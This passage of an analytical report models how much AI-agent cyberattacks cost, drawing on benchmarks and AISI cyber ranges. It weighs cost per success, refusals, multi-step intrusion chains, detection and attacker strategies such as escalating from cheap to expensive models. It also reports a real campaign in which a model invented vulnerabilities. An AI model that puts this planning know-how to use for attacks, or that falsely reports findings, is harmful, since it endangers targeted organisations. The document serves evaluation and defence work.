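Raising the cap from $0.80 to $2.10 added $18.45 to the total cost and raised the number of solves on the published measure from 29.7 to 33.7. These four extra solves cost about $4.60 each, compared with an average of $1.45 for the whole run. If we count successful attempts instead, the extra ones cost $1.53 each, compared with an average of $0.48. The extra successes were expensive because up to 28 attempts continued past $0.80 and only about 12 of them succeeded.

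The marginal cost is uncertain because there are only 39 tasks. Kassianik and colleagues estimate the gain from the higher cap at 10.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 4.3 to 17.1. If the extra spending is held fixed, that interval implies a marginal cost of about $2.80 to $11 per solve on the published measure.

Models also differ in how much a higher cap helps them. In an earlier run, Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 55.6% under the $0.80 cap to 74.4% with the full budget, while GPT-5.5 gained only 2.6 points because it had solved most tasks cheaply. A test with a low cap would therefore underestimate what Opus 4.8 can do for an attacker willing to pay more. DeepSeek v4 Pro had the lowest cap in the table but the highest cost per success, because it failed so often.

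### When some tasks always fall and others never do

The formula *c*/*p* assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. But a score of 30% can mean that the model solves each task in about 30% of attempts, or that it always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest. At $1 an attempt, *c*/*p* is $3.33 in both cases. In the first case, each task costs that much on average to solve. In the second, 30% of the tasks cost $1 each, and no number of attempts will solve the others.

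Milder differences between tasks also make the formula misleading. If half of the tasks have a 50% success rate and the other half have a 10% success rate, the average is again 30%. The easy tasks cost $2 each to solve and the hard ones $10, so solving a task picked at random costs $6 on average, not $3.33. In general, the average of *c*/*p* over the tasks is never lower than *c* divided by the average *p*, and it is higher whenever the success rates differ.

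Repeated attempts show that an agent's chance of success varies widely between tasks. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gave agents four attempts at each of 250 defensive tasks, in which the agent must find and repair flaws that the researchers planted in real software. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 64.2% of attempts. If it had that same chance on every attempt at every task, it would have passed about 42 tasks all four times, failed about 4 all four times and had mixed results on the other 200 or so. It actually passed 138 every time, failed 68 every time and had mixed results on only 44. Some of the 68 may be tasks that it refused, because CWE-bench counts refusals as failures.

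Repeated attempts at offensive tasks also solve fewer tasks than the average success rate would suggest. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark built on simulated networks, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 15.04% of attempts on average. Given three tries per task, it solved 21.95% of the tasks at least once. It would have solved 38.7% if the attempts were independent and the tasks equally difficult. The two extra tries therefore raised the share of solved tasks by less than half, even though they could triple the cost.

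Switching models can help when retrying the same one does not. On CWE-bench, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks that Astra never solved, and Astra solved 17 that Opus 5.5 never solved. The three leading agents together solved 226 of the 250 tasks, while the best one alone solved 198. Only 20 tasks went unsolved by all eleven agents in the study. An estimate based on one model can therefore make a target look impossible to break when a second model would break it on the first try.

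Cheap models make repeated attempts affordable. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 73.6% of the CWE-bench tasks at least once in four attempts at $0.04 each, while Astra solved 72.8% in four attempts at $3.87 each. If results on attack tasks resemble those on these repair tasks, an attacker would do best to start with the cheap model and pay for the expensive one only where the cheap one fails.

### Any victim or a chosen one

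Uneven success matters most to an attacker who has already picked his victim. Suppose an attempt costs $5, and 1% of the organisations that use some product have set it up so badly that the agent always gets in, while the agent never gets into the rest. A criminal who tries one organisation after another spends $500 per victim on average. Someone who wants to break into one particular water utility spends $5 and has a 99% chance of finding out that the agent can't do it. In that case, more attempts would not help, and he would have to pay for something different, such as a better model, an expert or a stolen login.

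A low cost per success on a benchmark is therefore good evidence that attacks on some targets are cheap, but much weaker evidence about the cost of attacking a particular power grid. The two attackers should also set different spending caps. The criminal can abandon each target once it becomes expensive, as with the $0.80 cap on DeepSeek v4 Flash, and move on to the next. The attacker with one target has to keep paying the marginal cost, which was about three times the average cost in that run.

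Irregular likewise recommends cost per success for attackers with many possible targets. It thinks the chance of success within a few attempts may matter more for a state that attacks one sensitive system.

A small calculation shows how a defender's reaction limits what money can buy. Let each attempt succeed with probability *p*, and let each failure have a probability *d* of making the defender close the route for good. The attacker's chance of ever getting in is

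*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d*).

If *p* is 5% and *d* is 20%, the attacker has about a 21% chance of getting in before he loses the route. At $10 an attempt, he spends about $42 on average before one or the other happens. Dividing $42 by 21% gives $200 per success, the same as *c*/*p* gives with no defender. That $200 is the right figure for a criminal who works through many such targets. An attacker with a single target still has only a 21% chance, and he cannot improve it by spending more on the same method.

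### What refusals do to the figure

A refusal costs almost nothing and usually counts as a failure, so it lowers both the success rate and the average spending. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 9.4% in Kassianik and colleagues' study, but it succeeded in all 11 attempts it did not refuse. Its published cost per solve, $0.42, is the lowest in the study because the whole run cost only $1.55. These refusals make Sol's success rate an unreliable guide to its hacking ability and its cost per solve an unreliable guide to what an attacker would pay. Claude Fable 5 refused everything, so it has no cost per success, and its score is not evidence that it lacks the ability.

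Kassianik and colleagues tested Sol again after their account passed OpenAI's identity verification, and it solved 87.2%, a rise of 78 points. They do not attribute the whole rise to verification, because the dates and perhaps the provider's systems also differed. GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell by only 7 points between the same two rounds, from 79.5% to 72.6%, which suggests that ordinary variation is far too small to explain Sol's rise.

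Leaving refusals out of the calculation creates the opposite error. GPT-5.6 Terra solved 77 of the 78 attempts that it did not refuse, or 99%, but only 85.5% of all attempts in the later round. The 99% is too high partly because the study counts only failed attempts as refusals, so leaving refusals out removes only failures. The AgentCyberRange results for Claude Opus 4.7 leave out 12 refused trials, while CWE-bench counts refusals as failures, so an analyst has to adjust for this difference before comparing costs across the two.

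Vals AI also counts refusals as failures in its CyberBench. In November 2026 it listed two entries for Claude Opus 5.5. The ordinary entry scored 55.36% at $2.85 per test, and one labelled "CVP", apparently run with fewer restrictions, scored 74.58% at $4.17. Dividing the cost per test by the score gives a cost per success of $5.15 for the ordinary entry and $5.59 for the CVP entry, so the restrictions changed the score much more than the cost per success.

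An attacker who gets refusals from an expensive model may not lose much by switching to a cheaper one. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Flash scored 75.36% on the same benchmark at $0.05 per test, or about 7 cents per success. The top-ranked model, Wonder, scored 80.36% at $3.66 per test, or $4.55 per success, which is almost 70 times as much. About half of these tests are repairs, so the ratio may differ for attacks alone.

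### What the dollar totals leave out

Kassianik and colleagues' Cybench totals cover only model tokens, so they leave out the cost of running the agent's commands. DeepSeek v4 Flash averaged 145 tool calls per attempt and GPT-5.5 averaged 21, so DeepSeek's total probably omits more machine time. On a real network, each extra command also gives a defender another chance to notice the attack.

Runs can also fail because of problems with the set-up. The GPT-5.5 run needed four launches because the first three hit a usage quota, and six of MiniMax M3's 117 attempts failed because of problems with the provider's service. The total cost may include the tokens used in a failed launch, but it excludes the time of the person who noticed the failure and restarted the run.

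Even a little human review can cost more than the model. One minute of checking per attempt, at $100 an hour, adds $1.67, more than four times the average token cost of a GPT-5.5 attempt ($0.36). An attacker may need less checking than a defender. As Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues point out, running an exploit shows whether it works, while a repair that blocks one exploit may leave others open or break the software.

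The totals also go out of date as prices and models change. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware, assuming the same price per token for both, and found that Astra's successful runs were substantially cheaper. Most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, so they still have no cost per success. Irregular recommends publishing token counts alongside dollar costs so that readers can update the estimates.

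### BountyBench and the value of a flaw

Whether a cost per success is worth paying depends on what the success is worth. *BountyBench* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attaches a dollar value to each of its 40 flaws, which come from 25 real software systems. The values are the rewards, from $10 to $30,485, that bug bounty programmes had offered to people who reported the flaws.

Each flaw has three tasks. In Detect, the agent gets the system and has to find a flaw without being told what to look for. In Exploit, it gets the original bug report and has to write a working exploit. In Patch, it has to repair the flaw without breaking the software. Zhang and colleagues also tested two levels of information between Detect and Exploit, telling the agent the general type of weakness in the first and adding the title of the bug report in the second.

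The first results, from May 2025, are out of date, but they show that detecting flaws was the expensive part of the work. With up to three attempts per task, the best scores were 12.5% for detecting flaws, 67.5% for exploiting them and 90% for patching them. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent $203 on tokens to detect 5% of the flaws and $63 to exploit 67.5%, so each successful detection cost about 43 times as much as each successful exploit. This ratio is very rough because the 5% is only two flaws, but it supports estimating the cost of finding a flaw separately from the cost of exploiting it.

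The best detector, OpenAI's Codex with the o3 model, found five flaws worth $3,720 in bounties, an average of $744 each. Its token costs for Detect were listed as $123. If that covers all 40 flaws, each successful detection cost about $25, which would be a large profit. But the published costs are "per task", and if that means per flaw, the total would be $4,920, or $984 per successful detection, which would be a loss. The first reading is more plausible because under the second, the eight agents with listed costs would have used about $87,000 in tokens.

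A hint about the type of weakness raised the value of the flaws that all agents together detected from $9,700 to $18,705. Zhang and colleagues note that there are fewer than 1,000 types, so an agent could try them one by one. But this could take several hundred times as many attempts to roughly double the value found, so it pays only if each attempt is extremely cheap or the agent can rule out most types at once.

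A bounty is what a programme pays to learn about a flaw, while a criminal might earn far more from the same flaw, or nothing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their totals do not account for the harm that exploits could cause. The totals also leave out the work of setting up the tests, which took up to tens of hours by hand for each system or task added.

Newer scores are scarce. The BountyBench leaderboard that *Scalable Delphi* (2026) reproduced from December 2025 still listed agents built on older models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1. *Co-RedTeam* (2026) reported better results in February 2026, from a system in which separate agents plan an attack, run it and evaluate the result. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, it exploited 65.0% of the flaws and detected 20.0% (eight flaws), while a simpler agent with the same model exploited 47.5% and detected 5.0% (two flaws). Google has since released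 stronger models, so these scores are probably below what attackers can now achieve.

False alarms add to the cost of detection. With the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, only 14.3% of the flaws Co-RedTeam reported, or one in seven, matched a known one. If a person spends half an hour checking each report at $100 an hour, each confirmed flaw costs $350 in labour on top of the tokens. The true figure may be lower, because some of the reports that matched nothing on BountyBench's list could have been right.

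In test runs for *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), agents also found three vulnerabilities and earned $20,000 from Google's reward programme. That would cover the token costs of more than 50,000 successful GPT-5.5 attempts on Cybench, which gives some idea of how often an agent could fail while looking for one valuable flaw and still break even.

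## How is the cost of a whole intrusion built up from its steps?

A single-task score covers only one step of an intrusion. An attacker who wants a utility's customer database may have to find a way in, steal a login, move between several machines and copy the data, and he fails if he can't complete every step. If there are ten steps and an agent has a 90% chance at each, it will complete all ten in a single attempt only about 35% of the time (0.9^10).

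The cost then depends on how much work each failure destroys. Suppose an attempt at a step costs $5. If every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, a pass lasts 6.5 steps on average and costs about $33. Dividing by the 35% success rate gives $93 per success. For *n* steps that each cost *c* and succeed with probability *p*, the expected cost is

*c* × (1/*p*^*n* − 1) / (1 − *p*).

If the attacker can keep his progress and repeat only the failed step, each step costs *c*/*p* on average. The whole intrusion then costs *n* × *c*/*p*, or $56.

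| Success rate per step | One pass succeeds | Restart after each failure | Retry only the failed step | Retry, with a person checking each attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | $10,230 | $100 | $267 |
| 80% | 11% | $208 | $63 | $167 |
| 90% | 35% | $93 | $56 | $148 |
| 99% | 90% | $53 | $51 | $135 |

The last column assumes that an agent loses its progress after a failure unless a person steps in, and that this person, who is paid $100 an hour, spends five minutes on each attempt. If the agent fails half of its steps, supervision saves almost $10,000. Once the agent succeeds at more than about 83% of steps, restarting is cheaper than paying the supervisor. An attacker with a reliable agent may therefore stop using people even where supervision would still raise the success rate.

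Real intrusions fall between the two extremes. An attacker can usually still use a stolen password after another step fails, but can lose their only foothold if a server crashes.

### How success falls along a chain

The formulas assume that steps are equally hard and independent, but measurements show they are not. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,148 simulated networks built from 287 different chains of published flaws. In each network, an agent has 300 turns and one hour to break into three machines in order, using each one to reach the next.

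The best model, Kimi-K3, broke into the first machine in 73.8% of runs, the first two in 64.2% and all three in 55.7%. If it had an independent 73.8% chance of breaking into each machine, it would have broken into all three in only 40% of runs. GPT-5.6 Luna broke into the first machine in 44.3% of runs and all three in 23.5%, compared with the 9% expected if the steps were independent. Estimating the chance of a full intrusion by cubing the first-machine success rate would therefore overstate the cost per success by about 40% for Kimi-K3 and 170% for Luna.

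One likely reason is that a model that refuses the task or gives up early fails at the first machine, so the runs that get past it contain fewer such failures. The later flaws may also have been easier to exploit. Even so, between 24.5% and 47.0% of runs that got into the first machine failed to finish, depending on the model.

These success rates are for whole runs, in which the agent can retry a step until it runs out of turns or time, so putting them into the retry formula would count the retries twice. Jiang and colleagues also kept only the 62.4% of candidate networks that an agent with exploit instructions had already broken through. The rates therefore apply to networks with a proven route to the target, which a real network may not have.

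The information the agent started with mattered more than the number of machines. For the results above, Jiang and colleagues told it which services to attack, their published flaws, and any logins it would need. When they gave it only an entry address and an objective, Kimi-K3's success rate fell from 55.7% to 15.4%. Adding a map of the network raised it only to 20.1%. If a run costs the same either way, an attacker with only the address and objective pays 3.6 times as much per success as one with the full information. Getting that information through reconnaissance would save money only if it cost less than the difference.

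Larger networks also require more tool calls per success. Increasing the number of visible machines from about 7 to about 50 lowered Kimi-K3's success rate from 60.8% to 50.2% and raised its median number of tool calls from 104 to 177. Dividing calls by success rate gives about 171 calls per success on the small networks and about twice as many, 353, on the large ones. The one-hour limit may account for some of this increase. The median DeepSeek-V4-Pro run on the largest networks took 63.7 minutes, slightly more than the official limit, which suggests that many attempts there ran out of time.

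### Steps an agent can do but cannot connect

Multiplying step scores can also make an intrusion look too easy. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes a private benchmark that the company built to test whole operations. Irregular studies real incidents and turns the attackers' decisions into attack trees, diagrams of the different routes to a goal and what each requires. It then builds new simulated organisations around these trees, some with simulated employees whom the agent can try to deceive.

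Irregular also tests models on isolated tasks in attacking networks, finding and exploiting flaws, and avoiding detection. In Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex did well on the isolated tasks but did not complete any scenarios. It often found a plausible way in, but then lost track of what it was doing over several stages or failed to change its approach when an early assumption proved wrong.

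The table compares three models. The fourth column is the product of the isolated scores, which is the success rate we would expect if a scenario consisted of exactly one task of each kind.

| Model | Network, exploitation and evasion scores | CyScenarioBench average | Product of the isolated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86%, 72%, 53% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94%, 85%, 51% | 27% | 41% |
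| GPT-6 Astra | 100%, 100%, 52% | 59% | 52% |

GPT-5.3-Codex and Sol scored lower on the scenarios than the product of their isolated scores, and Astra scored slightly higher. The product rose by 11 points between Sol and Astra while the scenario score more than doubled, so most of the improvement on scenarios did not show up in the isolated scores. This is probably because Astra is better at planning and recovering from mistakes, which isolated tasks hardly require. Irregular reports that Astra completed 9 of 10 scenarios at least once.

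These comparisons are rough. A scenario may need many tasks of one kind and none of another. Irregular also ran GPT-5.3-Codex in a different scaffold. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* counted 11 scenarios, while the later assessment counted 10. Irregular sells evaluations and worked with OpenAI on the Sol and Astra tests, and outsiders cannot check the scenarios it keeps private.

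A cost estimate should count the work of connecting the steps as a separate item. An attacker using GPT-5.3-Codex could have completed the isolated tasks cheaply but would have had to pay a person to plan the operation. With Astra, the attacker could leave the planning to the model in more than half of the attempts.

Attack trees also show why a single chain of steps can overstate an attacker's cost. The attacker has to pay for every step on a route, but if he can choose between routes, he pays only for the cheapest one that works. Alternative routes also improve his chance of success. If one route past an obstacle works 60% of the time and an independent alternative works 50% of the time, trying both gets him past it 80% of the time.

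### Finding the expensive stage

If a stage of an intrusion is already cheap, an AI that performs it perfectly saves the attacker little. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues made this the basis of Google DeepMind's method for testing its models in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). They argue that the main danger of AI in cyberattacks is a sudden fall in the cost of stages that used to need rare skills or months of work.

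They first choose a representative set of attacks, as statisticians choose a basket of goods to measure inflation. They then look for bottlenecks, the stages that are hardest for attackers, by considering how much time, effort and specialist knowledge each stage takes and how hard it is to repeat against many targets. Next they write tests for those bottlenecks. Finally, they run the tests on an AI model and combine the results into a score for how much the model could change the cost of the whole set of attacks.

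Suppose an intrusion takes 100 hours of skilled work at $100 an hour: 10 hours to study the target, 60 to build an exploit and 30 to move through the network. An AI agent that studies the target at no cost saves $1,000 of the $10,000 total, while one that only halves the exploit work saves $3,000. If AI later removes the exploit work altogether, the total falls to $4,000, and moving through the network becomes the largest remaining cost at $3,000.

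This calculation applies to an attacker who can already carry out every step. Someone who can neither build nor buy the exploit gains nothing from cheaper reconnaissance, because the attack still fails. An analyst therefore has to specify the attacker before deciding which stage is the bottleneck.

A fixed basket of attacks doesn't account for people switching to whatever has become cheaper, a problem economists know from inflation statistics. Suppose one route into a hospital costs $10,000 and another costs $12,000. If AI cuts the cost of the second to $3,000, the average falls by 41%, but the attacker's cost falls by 70% because he switches routes. If AI cuts it only to $10,500, the average still falls, but the attacker's cost stays at $10,000. Rodriguez and colleagues expect attackers to adapt and want to keep updating the basket, but an average over even a current basket can mislead.

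The evidence comes from more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat analysts collected from groups in more than 20 countries. These records show what attackers asked AI to do. They are weaker evidence of where attackers most needed help, since people tend to use a tool for what it already does well.

Rodriguez and colleagues worked with outside organisations to write 50 new challenges and tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on them. It solved 12 of the challenges and succeeded in 209 of 1,270 attempts (16%). Its solve rate was 40% on operational security (avoiding detection and attribution), 30% on developing malicious software, 11% on reconnaissance and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. They concluded that the model could not carry out a whole attack or give significant help with a high-impact one.

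The model's mistakes fit the chain arithmetic, since it often got the details of a command wrong and a longer sequence gave it more chances to do so. Rodriguez and colleagues think it did better on operational security partly because those tasks needed fewer steps in a row. The 40% result is also partly due to the generous amount of information the model was given. In one task, it had to search a large file system without triggering an alarm, and it succeeded in 50% of attempts when it could see how the alarm worked but only 5% when it could not.

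The scores are now out of date. Gemini 2.0 Flash was weakest at exploiting vulnerabilities, while GPT-6 Astra succeeds every time on Irregular's exploitation tasks and fails almost half the time on evasion. The scores come from different tasks and are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the bottleneck has moved from exploitation to evasion. The framework's results are also mostly solve rates, so an analyst would still need the hours or money that people spend on each stage to estimate attacker cost. Few published sources provide those figures.

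### The Last Ones

A cyber range avoids some of this guesswork because it measures the whole chain at once. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company, across four subnetworks and about 20 machines. The agent starts inside the network without a login and has to reach a protected database. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens.

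In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 runs. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A month later, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 runs.

If all 32 steps were equally hard and a run ended at its first failure, a 30% success rate for the whole run would mean a 96.3% success rate on each step, and a 60% rate would mean 98.4%. A gain of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the share of completed attacks. This makes it hard to forecast completed attacks from partial progress, because a model that never finishes may need only a small improvement to start finishing regularly.

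Some steps were probably harder than others. The seven unfinished runs in April must have averaged about 18 steps for the overall average to be 22. If all steps had been equally hard, those seven would have averaged about 12. Seven runs are too few to prove much, but the difference suggests that a few difficult steps late in the attack stopped most of them.

The average number of steps completed is also a poor measure of what the attacker has gained. An attacker who wants the database does not get 69% of its value by completing 22 of 32 steps. Unless he has obtained something else he can sell, such as working logins, he has paid for the whole run and gained nothing.

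At $100 an hour, 20 hours of human work cost $2,000. An agent that finishes 30% of its runs is cheaper if each run costs less than $600, which is 30% of $2,000. According to The Decoder, AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run on its ranges at about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If a Mythos Preview run had cost the same as an Opus run, each success at the 30% rate would have cost about $283, but newer models are often more expensive. DeepSeek's lower cost per run would save money only if the model could finish the attack often enough.

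The comparison with $2,000 also assumes that the expert always succeeds and that the agent needs no supervision. AISI's 20 hours is an estimate, and an expert might need several attempts too.

### What ten runs can establish

Ten runs leave the true success rate very uncertain. For 3 successes in 10, the 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 60% by the Wilson method, which works reasonably well for small samples. An attacker would therefore need between 1.7 and 9.3 attempts per success on average. At the assumed $85 a run, each success could cost from about $140 to $790.

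The same uncertainty affects an attacker who wants to be nearly sure of success. If the true success rate is 30%, nine independent runs give a 96% chance of at least one success. If it is 11%, nine runs give only about a 64% chance, and the attacker would need 28 to reach 96%. At the 30% rate, running nine agents at once would be faster but cost $765, while running them one after another and stopping at the first success would cost about $272 on average.

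Runs against a real network would not be independent, because each attack could change the network that the next one faces. AISI can avoid this by giving each run a fresh copy of the range.

Even the improvement from 3 to 6 successes could have been chance. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives a *p*-value of 0.37, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. The newer version also completed AISI's industrial range, Cooling Tower, which the older one had not, and this makes a real improvement more likely. For GPT-5.5, The Decoder reported 2 successes in 10 on The Last Ones and AISI later reported 3 in 10, which lowers the estimated cost per success by a third.

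More runs would make the estimated success rate more precise, but testers need about 81 runs to estimate a 30% success rate to within 10 percentage points. At $85 each, those runs would cost almost $6,900 for one model on one range. Testing on several ranges may be a better use of the money, because even a precise success rate on The Last Ones applies to only one simulated company.

### Zero Energy and the price of getting in

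By December 2026, AISI had a harder test than The Last Ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range with stronger security and no planted attack route. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), the range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and the agent has to gain administrative control of the research systems.

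Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

When every run succeeds, the cost per success is the average cost of a run. The medians are a reasonable guide to that average, though a few very long runs could make it higher. A perfect record in 12 runs is still compatible with a true success rate as low as 76%, which would raise GPT-6.2 Astra's cost per success from $168 to about $222. The range is much narrower than for Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, despite a similar number of runs, because the cost per success varies little when the success rate is near 100%.

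The change from no successes with Sol to only successes with Astra could come from a small improvement at each step, because the success rates of the steps multiply. In a 50-step attack, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 99% increases the chance of finishing from 0.5% to 61%. But greater reliability is probably not the whole explanation. AISI found that the Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen on earlier ranges. They may have completed steps that Sol could not have done in any number of attempts.

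The $168 leaves out the beginning of the attack, which a real attacker would have to pay for. Help Net Security reports that a network misconfiguration let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The models had no logins, but started further inside the network than AISI had intended.

How much the computing cost matters depends on the victim. At the access brokers' average price of $439, access and computing together would cost about $607, still within an OC1 budget. But access that cheap is unlikely to get an attacker into a network as well protected as Zero Energy. If the attacker instead paid the $113,275 average that Rapid7 reports for a large organisation, using a free model would reduce the total cost by less than 0.2%.

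For such a target, access is the bottleneck, and AI would make the attack much cheaper only if an agent could break in from outside for less than the access broker charges. According to Mathur, AISI plans to run the next version of Zero Energy from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside. The difference in cost between the two starting points would directly estimate what an agent spends to get in.

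## What do sandboxed tests leave out of the estimate?

Sandboxed tests leave out the cost of getting in, along with other costs. Researchers run these tests on isolated systems they control, and the difference between performance there and performance against real, defended systems is called the sandbox gap. Most of the omissions make a real attack more expensive than its benchmark cost, but some make it cheaper. These omissions affect different parts of attacker cost, so an estimator can't assume that they cancel out.

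### What makes real attacks more expensive

Many tests, like The Last Ones, start after the attacker has got in. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways: flaws in internet-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or remote services. Benchmarks such as CVE-Bench cover the first of these. A low score or a high cost on these benchmarks is weak evidence about an attacker who tricks an employee into handing over a password.

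Most test networks also have nobody defending them. AISI's early ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the agent was not penalized for actions that would trigger an alert. Zero Energy's machines had automated protection, but Help Net Security reports that no person or AI was there to respond to an attack. AISI had also turned off a group of Windows security features that didn't work well in the simulation. Poor simulation of defense was a known weakness of hacking tests long before Zero Energy. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) lists poor representation of defensive monitoring among the limitations of CTFs.

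A CTF contestant has reason to keep trying because he knows the flag exists and can be reached, but an attacker doesn't know whether his target has a weakness he can exploit. Suppose one company in four has a weakness that his agent can exploit, breaking into that company costs $100, and he gives up on each of the others after spending $200. He abandons three targets on average for every success, so each success costs him $700. A test that included only the vulnerable company would put the cost at $100. This objection applies less to Zero Energy because AISI planted no route into the research systems, but it is still a single network, and a route turned out to exist.

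Agents in tests usually find out for certain whether they have succeeded. Wei, in *The “Bubble” of Risk*, argues that this is true of hacking in general, since an attacker has either breached a system or not. It is less true of the steps before the breach, where an agent may mistakenly identify a flaw and then spend hours trying to exploit it. Irregular notes that in GTG-1002, a real hacking campaign that used a frontier model, the model sometimes reported vulnerabilities that did not exist. The human operators routinely checked its output, and a benchmark's token cost doesn't include that labour.

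Testers also choose the goal. AISI told the agents in Zero Energy to take over one particular administrator account. A criminal has to work out which data a company would pay to get back, and a saboteur has to learn which systems keep a physical process running. Either may need weeks of study before giving an agent such a precise objective.

The simplicity of test networks could make the estimate too high or too low. Zero Energy was small and ran entirely on the company's own premises, with no real users and none of the old systems that accumulate in most organisations. A larger network takes longer to understand, but its users can be tricked and its old systems may have flaws that nobody will fix. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, says that Zero Energy may be more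 secure than many live company networks. For those companies, an estimate based on Zero Energy could overstate the cost of the part of the attack that the test covers.

### What detection does to the cost

The earlier formula for a defender who closes a route after a failed attempt also works for each step of an intrusion. If *p* is the success rate per attempt and *d* the chance that a failure loses the target for good, the attacker gets through a step with probability

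*s* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d*),

and through *n* such steps with probability *s*^*n*. For each target he wins, he therefore loses 1/*s*^*n* − 1 others on average. Each attempt has a probability (1 − *p*) × *d* of losing a target, so if an attempt costs *c*, his cost per success is

*c* × (1/*s*^*n* − 1) / ((1 − *p*) × *d*).

The table applies this to ten steps at $5 an attempt, assuming the attacker keeps his progress until a defender removes him. All inputs are illustrative.

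| Success rate per attempt | Targets won if *d* = 0 | Targets won if *d* = 0.1 | Targets won if *d* = 0.5 | Cost per success if *d* = 0 | Cost per success if *d* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 39% | 1.7% | $100 | $1,133 |
| 80% | 100% | 78% | 31% | $63 | $112 |
| 90% | 100% | 90% | 58% | $56 | $72 |
| 99% | 100% | 99% | 95% | $51 | $52 |

Without detection, an agent that succeeds on half its attempts eventually compromises every target, and it costs less than twice as much per compromised target as an agent that succeeds on 90%. If detection ends the attack after half of all failures, the 90% agent still compromises 58% of its targets, while the 50% agent compromises fewer than 2% and costs almost 16 times as much per compromised target.

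The difference grows once the attacker has to pay for access to each new target. At the brokers' average price of $439, the 90% agent spends about $754 on access per success, and the 50% agent about $25,300. Cheap, unreliable models are therefore much better value in an undefended test than on a monitored network. An attacker who expects to be noticed has a reason to pay more for reliability instead of choosing the model with the lowest cost per success, as they might if they could retry freely.

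This model overestimates reliable agents' chances of success because it assumes that only failures attract attention. Copying a large database can set off an alarm even when the copy succeeds. If each successful step had a 5% chance of ending the intrusion, an agent that never failed would complete ten steps only 60% of the time. Agents that are better at hacking are also not necessarily harder to catch. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol at exploitation but was hardly better at evasion.

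Speed also matters on a monitored network. If defenders take 24 hours on average to notice an intruder, and are equally likely to notice in each hour until they do, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run of 15.4 hours would have a 53% chance of finishing unnoticed, compared with 17% for GPT-6 Astra's 42.6 hours. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports a GPT-6.2 Astra solve in just over five hours. A run that fast would have an 81% chance. These percentages depend on the assumed 24-hour average, and a faster agent may also be easier to detect.

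AI agents may get caught in different ways from human intruders, so an estimate of their chance of detection based on records of human intruders may be wrong. The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* describes research by the security company Horizon3, in which 21 AI models fell for decoys, such as fake login details, 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human hackers. If every attacker met one decoy and falling for it ended the attack, 63% of humans would get past it but only 21.5% of AI agents would. Horizon3's chief executive promotes decoys as a defence, and this difference could shrink if attackers learn to make their agents better at spotting them.

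The timing of failures also matters, because an attacker who fails late loses more work. The Straits Times also reports on tests of ten frontier models by another security company, Ensign InfoSecurity. All ten got into its test system, a step Ensign called trivial, but at least half then struggled to steal logins and move between systems consistently. On a defended network, those later failures would waste whatever the attacker had spent on getting in.

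### What makes real attacks cheaper

Tests that cap tokens can underestimate what a model would do for an attacker with a larger budget. The caps mattered little for older models, because most stopped making progress early and extra tokens only raised the cost. AISI, working with Irregular, found that this had changed since November 2025, with recent models able to make productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger.

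The Decoder reports AISI's estimate that raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million increases the best models' time horizon from about two hours to 14. At about $85 per 100 million tokens, the figure given earlier for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, an attempt costs at most about $2 under the lower cap and $42.50 under the higher one. Fourteen hours of expert work at $100 an hour costs $1,400. An analyst who used only the lower-cap result might assume that the attacker has to hire an expert for a 14-hour task, when an agent could often complete it for less than $50 an attempt.

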